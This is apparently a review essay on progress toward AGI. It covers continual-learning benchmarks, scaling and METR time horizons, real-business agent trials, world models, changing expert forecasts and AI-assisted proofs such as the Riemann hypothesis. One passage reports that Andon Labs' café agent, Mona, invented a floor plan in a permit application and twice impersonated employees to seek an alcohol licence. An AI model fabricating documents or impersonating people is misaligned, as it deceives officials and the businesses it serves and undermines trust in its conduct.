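| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
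| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| A playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |

The best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Its gains were largest in sales forecasting and tracking radio transmitters, and small in poker, disease studies and, more surprisingly, adapting to a codebase. Agents often kept an early wrong assumption even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

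Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. In their tests, the full history outperformed notes and ACE, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system matched it at the same cost, and the margins of error are wide. It is safer to conclude that more elaborate memory has not brought a reliable advantage. The tests ran for only tens of problems, which favours keeping the full history. They also included no method that updates weights, so they cannot show whether such methods would do better.

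How much an agent appears to learn also depends on how its tasks relate to each other. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks with sequences designed so that parts of earlier solutions could be reused later. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they took up new experience on the designed sequences, but these differences were largely hidden on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. An agent in a real job would face something between the two, because its tasks would overlap without having been designed to.

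*ContinualSkillBench* reports somewhat better results. It has five domains, each with 100 linked subtasks ordered by difficulty. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence, though the benefit varied greatly between models and domains.

The *Continual Learning Exam* of October 2026 tested newer models on work closer to an actual job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each consisting of five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, obtains security approval and writes a notice for customers. The agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, before it can move on to the next assignment. The best combination of model and agent software, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42.2 per cent of the assignments with one attempt at each.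 Feedback and a second attempt raised this to 47.7 per cent, and it finished all five assignments in 23.3 per cent of tasks.

With feedback, the median pass rate across the 17 combinations of model and scaffold fell from 62.5 per cent for the first assignment to 8.3 per cent for all five. Most of this fall comes from requiring a pass on every assignment, rather than from a failure to learn. An agent with a constant 62.5 per cent chance of passing each assignment would complete all five only 9.5 per cent of the time. Later assignments also have longer checklists, so the added difficulty could hide some learning. Measuring it would require repeating the test with the agent's memory wiped before each task, a comparison the paper recommends but does not include.

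### Whether AGI has to wait for it

Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, though nobody has a way to measure such a fraction. He and Javed argue that training a model once cannot be enough, based on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant updating. On this view, making a model larger only delays the point at which its knowledge no longer fits its circumstances.

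Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that ideas very close to existing ones might be enough for continual learning. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he pointed out that models already learn within the context, and suggested that developers might train them specifically to do this well, or update the weights while a context is still open. Demis Hassabis named memory as a key missing capability in the same month.

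Others see the lack of continual learning mainly as a problem of product design. In Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor and co-founder of the company, says the failure to learn from an organisation's experience is not necessarily a fundamental limit of the architecture. His company is developing a second model that continually learns how an organisation works and adjusts each prompt before it reaches the main model, whose weights never change. He has a commercial reason to believe this will work, but the approach is a real alternative to retraining a frontier model for every customer.

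These positions differ on whether an agent can put what it needs to learn into words and fit them into its context. In the database test it could, since one line would record that electronics prices are in cents. The agents that failed there had somewhere to store the lesson but needed better judgement about what to keep and when to discard it. A more capable model might have that judgement without any new method of learning. The benchmark results offer little support for this so far. Claude Opus 4.7, which is larger and newer than Sonnet 4.6, gained 19.5 per cent with its full history, less than Sonnet 4.6 did, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

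The strongest evidence that AI can progress without continual learning comes from the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin recalls that many experts had recently said agents would need continual learning before they could do substantial jobs. Within two months, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning in that time. He credits more computing, more data and reinforcement learning, which made each step of a long task less likely to fail. Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right will complete 100 steps in a row 37 per cent of the time, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right will do so 90 per cent of the time.

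So an agent can carry out long, well-specified tasks without learning from one to the next. The usual measure of progress is poorly suited to showing whether it can also replace an experienced employee. METR, a research organisation, rates coding tasks by how long they take human professionals who have never seen the codebase before. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the codebase well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. The comparison therefore leaves out much of what people gain by learning on the job, which is where a model with fixed weights should fall behind.

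Results in business are consistent with such a shortfall. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, cited by Tech.eu, 80 per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings. Girolami and his colleagues attribute much of the difference to know-how that exists only in employees' heads and never reaches the model. They may be partly right, but slow reorganisation and the cost of checking AI's work could produce the same figures.

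Whether continual learning counts as a missing advance also depends on the definition of AGI. Under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, good enough notes and retrieval would be enough, and routine engineering might fix their remaining faults. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues tests storage without external tools, so an agent that relied on notes would score zero for storage however well it did its job, and continual learning would still be a missing advance.

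## Whether scaling current methods is enough

Khoja and Hiscott's count of one missing breakthrough is right only if routine work closes every other gap. Much of that work is scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models without changing the basic method. Scaling and reinforcement learning made agents useful for large programming projects at the end of 2025, even though there was no visible progress on continual learning. Researchers disagree about whether the same approach will work for everything else people do.

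### The case for scaling

The case has three steps and begins with pretraining. A model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing. A simple version of the curve is

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the error and C is the amount of computing. E is the error that would remain however large the model, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A and α from smaller models, so a company can forecast roughly how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it. The error falls steadily, but each further reduction takes much more computing. If α were 0.05, ten times as much computing would cut the removable error (L − E) by 11 per cent, and halving the removable error would take about a million times as much. OpenAI published a record in November 2026 of how its models' perplexity, a standard measure of this error, had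 improved, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*.

Developers can't tell from a lower prediction error which skills a model will have. In the second step, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, they can target the skills they want by setting tasks that exercise them. Wiblin says coding was the companies' top priority in late 2025, and that they tend to make very large gains when they concentrate on one narrow skill.

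The third step in the argument links reliability to task length. As the earlier 100-step example showed, a small gain in reliability at each step makes an agent far more likely to finish a long task. If an agent fails each step with probability ε, the longest task it will complete half the time is about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at a failure rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the length. Correcting mistakes also lowers the failure rate, so an agent that slips on 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine in ten of those slips also reaches 693 steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports this link, finding that agents often had the skill for each single action but struggled to string many actions together.

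The arithmetic assumes that every step carries the same small risk of failure, but other METR data contradict this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, around the length it could complete half the time. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were random slips, with an even chance of success on each run, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Much of the failure must therefore come from something specific to the task, such as a skill that the model lacks. More training might supply that skill, but reducing random slips would not.

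Scaling also needs chips. Wiblin reports that the computing available for AI roughly triples every year, partly because AI companies divert chips and memory from other uses such as phones and gaming. By 2030 they will be taking such a large share of production that he expects this growth to slow. Companies could still use more computing to run finished models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that when AI succeeds at METR's tasks, it costs about 3 per cent as much as a person. A company could so use about 30 times more computing on an important task before the AI cost as much as an employee. Wiblin expects that this would improve performance only once, and not necessarily by much.

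### The measured record

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits each model's results to a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people t hours, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. It measures how hard a task is. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

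The horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. By July 2026, Wiblin says, the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, though METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Horizons are much shorter under a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a horizon of about four hours at that standard for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

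METR tried to get past this ceiling on 20 November 2026 with an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

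Two outside analyses support the trend more strongly than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this evidence, the doublings since 2025 represent more progress than those just before them.

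Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of subjects by combining results from about 40 benchmarks into one score. Scores rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived, though Wiblin notes that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. Epoch estimates the recent pace at 14 points a year. On OpenAI's internal version, the pace has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months, so the index and METR's chart roughly agree.

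Anthropic's models may be improving faster still. METR estimated from the company's internal data that their scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Wiblin had suggested in July that a jump at Mythos came mainly from one unusually large pretraining run, but METR's later estimate also includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the speedup. METR credited most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in that forecast, and warned that the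 index covers easily checked tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

The sharpest rise was on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, where the best score went from about 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different scaffold, but that increase does not reflect further months of progress. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini Neon.

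None of these scales can show how far AI still is from AGI. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a point on a benchmark may represent a small gain in ability or a very large one, whereas a degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. The figures do establish that progress has not stalled, at least on work that a program can score.

### Work that is hard to check

One argument against scaling is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check a model's progress quickly and often, which is hard to do for most jobs. The head of a company, for example, has to decide which problems deserve attention, may wait months for the effects of a decision, and may never find out whether it was right. Developers can't easily turn this work into thousands of automatically graded practice attempts. The lack of feedback also makes mistakes harder to catch during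 the work itself, because a manager who has chosen the wrong market gets no signal comparable to the failed test that alerts a coding agent to an error.

OpenAI's records of its own research show how far benchmark results carry over to real work. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely by kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

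Naam argues that such data undermine the famous charts. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. METR times people who are new to a codebase, which could account for a factor of up to ten, but that leaves a factor of at least three or four unexplained.

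Naam also says the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's figures look better at lower reliability. Agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months. The range of tasks agents can sometimes complete may be growing faster than the range they can complete dependably, and a company that wants to replace an employee needs dependable work.

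Other tests try to approximate whole jobs. Wiblin reviewed the following results in July 2026.

| Test | What the AI does | Starting point or earlier result | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
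| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | Finished with about $1,000 (2025) | Finished with about $10,000 |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of simulated office work in fields such as product management | None, as the test was new | Claude Fable completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
| Café in Stockholm (Andon Labs) | Runs a real café with two human baristas | $18,000 in the bank | $2,000 after two months |
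| Shop in San Francisco (Andon Labs) | Runs a real shop | $94,000 in the bank | $64,000 after three months |

The results get worse as the work becomes less structured. GDPval shows the largest improvement, but people with at least 14 years' experience had already defined each task, and defining the task is often a hard part of a job. The graders also changed from people in September 2025 to AI systems for the later answers, and a human panel might have been less generous. But less than a year earlier, AI graders still preferred the human answers, so some of the gain is probably real.

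On Vending-Bench 2, models made ten times as much money as they had a year before, but the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The models rarely stopped to work out how to maximise profit. The comparison is flawed because the best strategy involves talking suppliers into almost giving away their stock, and some newer models score lower because developers trained them to avoid ruthless tactics. AA-Briefcase requires an agent to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance competing demands. The 3 per cent score counts only tasks the model got entirely right, so it understates how much useful work the model did.

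Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, gave its agents the broadest responsibilities. Mona, which ran a café, arranged electricity and broadband, hired the baristas and managed them over Slack. It sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. It invented the floor plan in an application for outdoor seating, and twice impersonated employees to try to get an alcohol licence. Luna, which ran a shop in San Francisco, was fairly good at daily operations but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Both businesses lost money, though the shop's losses were mostly due to rent, and many cafés run by people fail too. We can't tell from the bank balances how much worse the agents were than human managers, because no people ran similar businesses on the same budget for comparison.

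It is also unclear whether the gap between clean and messy work is closing. Models are improving at both, but Wiblin says there is no common unit for comparing the two. For example, a tenfold rise in vending profits can't be compared with three doublings of a time horizon. There was also little past data on messy work, since Andon Labs' shops had been open for only two or three months and AA-Briefcase had no earlier scores. METR's new judgement tasks are a first step towards a better comparison. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and according to Newsroom America the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR would have to repeat such tests on later models to find a trend.

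Whether scaling current methods is enough depends on how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. More reinforcement learning on code and mathematics could eventually produce a competent manager if the effect is strong, or a superhuman programmer that is still mediocre at running a café if it is weak. Wiblin found no public measurement that settles this, although the companies may have made some privately. METR found similar exponential growth in several domains outside software, from different starting levels. This makes it less likely that progress is confined to coding, but it doesn't show what will happen in work with no agreed way to score success.

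### Whether AI needs a world model

LeCun thinks scaling won't give large language models a world model, a system that learns to predict how the physical world behaves and what its own actions would change. A small child learns that a dropped cup falls by watching it happen, whereas a language model learns mostly from descriptions, which leave out much of what everyone can see. LeCun argues that AI needs a world model to plan, because it has to compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one.

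He has also argued that if every word a language model writes carries some risk of leading it away from a correct answer, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. Time horizons have since grown far beyond what this argument would suggest, because error rates fell and agents learned to correct mistakes. His argument about the physical world does not depend on this one.

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A video model that predicts every pixel of the next frame wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA instead predicts a compressed description of the frame, which can keep the tree's position and omit the leaves' movement. In 2025 researchers at Meta, including LeCun, tested a version called V-JEPA on pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as an object that ceases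 to exist while hidden behind a screen. V-JEPA's prediction errors were larger for the impossible videos, so the errors could be used to identify them. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could process video, scored much closer to chance.

That result supports LeCun's design, at least for simple physics. A later model, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, and then controlled robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories. It succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of its attempts to pick up and place new objects. But by October 2025 no model had come close to passing IntPhys 2, the harder physics test. None of these experiments tested whether a world model would help with law, accounting or other abstract work.

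ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence against the strongest form of LeCun's view. To do well, Astra had to work out how an unfamiliar environment responded to its moves, which is a limited kind of world modelling. The games are far simpler than a kitchen, so they don't show that scaling will produce physical understanding. Whether AGI needs that understanding depends on the definition, since Hassabis's requires physical skill and the one in OpenAI's Charter does not.

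### Changed evidence and changed definitions

The clearest change of mind in response to new evidence came from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding team. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said they would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had never felt "this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. He changed his view because the models had improved, notably with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, not because he had redefined "agent". Tens of thousands of other programmers reported similar experiences. However, he was talking about programming, where feedback is unusually good, and did not predict that agents would soon manage companies.

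Hassabis moved his date for AGI much closer during 2026. In December 2025 he thought scaling alone might be enough for AGI, but suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would also be needed. He put AGI five to ten years away, and repeated that estimate at Davos in January. By 18 February his estimate was five to eight years, Observer (2026) reported from a summit in New Delhi. In May he said "2030 plus or minus a year", and in October he gave two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

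His list of missing abilities did not shrink to match. In February it included long-term planning, continual learning and "true creativity", and in April he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him on the podcast 20VC, where he listed several major advances still to come and said returns from scaling were "a bit less than they were at the start". He seems to expect the missing advances sooner, rather than to think fewer are needed.

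Part of his reason is the progress of autonomous agents. That progress is relevant to planning and consistency, but it provides little evidence that AI will be able to devise new theories of physics or control athletic robots, which his definition also requires. He has not publicly relaxed that definition, and his proposed test of rediscovering Einstein's work is as demanding as anything he said at Davos. Tom's Guide reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, so his dates may be partly warnings rather than plain estimates. On 20VC he even presented his view as unchanged since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years.

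Marcus highlighted the difference between the January and May forecasts and agreed with the January one. Like Hassabis at Davos, he argues that AI can solve hard problems people pose but is nowhere near true invention or human physical skill, so he expects no AGI this decade. He has also argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and should be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

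The weak results on messy work are consistent with Marcus's view that something is missing, but they don't show that symbols are the remedy. Karpathy's reversal and the rise on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that progress has not stopped, and recent mathematical results make it harder to distinguish solving a problem from inventing an idea. Marcus has not changed his definition of AGI or his forecast. Hassabis shares that definition but now expects AGI within three years, so they disagree about how quickly research will supply what is missing. Brockman claims that the AGI era has begun, but he and Hassabis were judging the same generation of models by different standards.

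## Whether AI can make original discoveries

Hassabis gives original thought more weight than anything else in his definition of AGI. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he thinks fixed question sets such as SWE-bench mostly measure how well developers have tuned a model for narrow tasks. A model can pass an exam because its training data contained many similar questions, but that data can't include an idea nobody has had yet.

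"Discovery" covers several achievements. One is solving a problem that someone else has posed, where it is clear in advance what would count as an answer. Another is posing a good problem, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1859 with a conjecture about prime numbers that occupied mathematicians for 167 years. A third is replacing the framework in which people think. Einstein did this in 1905, without anyone having set him the question, when he dropped the assumption that two events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone.

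### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether an AI can devise scientific frameworks: an AI with only pre-1901 knowledge must arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905 without hints. These discoveries include special relativity, the explanation of the photoelectric effect, the theory of Brownian motion and the equation E = mc².

An ordinary model can't be used for this test because its training data already include extensive material on relativity. Developers would have to train a new model from scratch, using only documents from before the cut-off. Far less text survives from that period than is now available on the internet, so the model might fail only because it had too little training data.

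A pass would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge could leak into the training data. A library might file a 1925 reprint of an 1890 textbook under 1890, even though the reprint has a new preface about Einstein. The people who write examples for fine-tuning have all learned modern physics, and they could give hints through their wording without noticing. The question can also leak the answer, since asking a model what would follow if light had the same speed for every observer gives away much of special relativity.

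The exact cut-off also matters. Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that matter emits energy in fixed units, and Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect extended this idea to light. Moving the cut-off back by a month would leave the model much more to discover. Testers would also need a rule against lucky guesses, since a model might generate relativity among a million theories without identifying it as the right one.

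Unsolved problems avoid most of these difficulties because they have no published answers that could leak. Mathematics has many such problems, and AI systems solved a notable number of them in 2026.

### The unit distance conjecture

In February the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem that he had worked on for several weeks. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that the model took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration. In May an internal OpenAI model solved a much harder problem by disproving an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

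The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing give 12 such pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. A finer grid gives more. With whole-number coordinates, the point (0, 0) is exactly 5 away from 12 others, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3), so shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes those distances one unit. Most points in a large grid are then one unit from 12 others instead of four, and the total approaches 6n.

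Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions. Finding them means finding numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways, which is a problem in number theory. Erdős used this in 1946 to construct arrangements with about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so the exponent would always approach 1. OpenAI's model found a family of arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however large n becomes.

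The AI used sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to this problem, according to Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria. He presents it as an example of an AI exploring an open problem with minimal human guidance. He has many worries about AI-driven science, but he treats this result as established, citing OpenAI.

### From July to October

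In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, said he had used Claude to solve the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The next month Anthropic reported progress on a subject close to the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function determine how evenly the primes are spread, and Riemann conjectured that they all have real part 1/2, except for a well-understood set at the negative even integers.

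Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a known result about the zeros, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and a colleague and Claude translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

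OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The effort used 10,000 AI agents and cost $15 million, according to Guardian figures cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully checked it by late November.

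This result also raised a new form of the leakage problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the route they were following. Some critics alleged that OpenAI had used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denied this. An unsolved problem is therefore a reliable test of originality only if the developer has not received anyone's unfinished solution.

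On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming all of them could take some time, so the manuscripts can't yet be counted as 722 established theorems.

The same day, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker hypothesis, the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1, but the zeros need not lie on Riemann's line. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see the weaker hypothesis proved in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

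### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unresolved until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might prove it together by 2050.

The hypothesis matters because it limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula gets the count wrong by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, then for all but small x the error in counting the primes up to x is less than

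√x · ln x / 8π

which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. The same guarantee holds for numbers far too large to check by counting.

Alpöge's announcement was a four-page note on his website. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes it at length, including a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards the right setting, that Claude then found the decisive step, and that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

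The strategy apparently adapts an older proof of a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. One method of proof, developed by Sergei Stepanov, bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

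This repeated counting, called multiplicity, has no obvious equivalent for the whole numbers. According to Alpöge, Claude replaced multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. He expected the step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A small program called the kernel checks such code against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

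Volunteers checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports four findings. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. The successful compilation and the checkers' acceptance would mean little without the vetted statement and the exact match, because a flawless proof of a subtly different statement would not settle the question.

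ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes an analysis which found that the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the 17-million-line proof. Much of the rest built up established theory that Lean's library lacked. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Claude wrote all the code for both under the researchers' direction. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter version a day later and found no errors, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also reported favourable results, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

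The theorem is now very unlikely to be false, but mathematicians don't yet understand why it is true. When the short version appeared, no mathematician had read it through. Rubinstein was using Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write an explanation, but it was still incomplete at 265 pages.

Mathematicians' criticisms mostly concern this lack of understanding. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several of them. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof doesn't explain. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was more positive and thought the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

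In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the $1 million it offers for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those rules require publication and two years of scrutiny, so the delay does not indicate doubt about the proof.

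### Whether the systems only recombine known ideas

Sceptics can accept all these proofs and still deny that they are original. A model trained on most of the world's mathematics has access to a vast number of techniques, and perhaps it only tries them in new combinations. Keating's comments on the quasi-Riemann proof partly support this objection. He said the proof used many things that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

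The unit distance result fits the same description. The conjecture was famous, and the tools came from number theory, an established field. Even the link between them was not entirely new, since Erdős's own grid relied on sums of two squares. The model used more powerful number theory to develop that link much further than anyone else had.

But much human discovery recombines existing ideas too. Einstein extended Planck's proposal about energy, and his general relativity used the geometry of curved spaces that Riemann had introduced about sixty years earlier. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Tao as saying in March that problems like the Riemann hypothesis are prized partly because solving them should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard, finding a new connection counts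 as a discovery.

The objection is also too broad if any use of existing tools counts as recombination. Every step in a Lean proof follows from a few axioms and earlier definitions, so no proof could qualify as original. It is more useful to ask why specialists had not found the combination themselves. In the unit distance case, they probably missed it because few people know both combinatorial geometry and advanced number theory well. Jeannot argues that training on every discipline at once makes language models naturally good at finding such connections. This strength may differ from Einstein's, but it produced an answer that human experts had missed.

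The Riemann proof may turn out to be more original. Keating's first impression was that it differed completely from the quasi-Riemann proof. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, doubted that any human was about to find it, though he had seen only Alpöge's note. But the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which still had substantial gaps. If people start using the chain of theta lifts on other problems, that will be good evidence of a new idea. Nobody can judge the proof's originality well until more mathematicians understand the argument.

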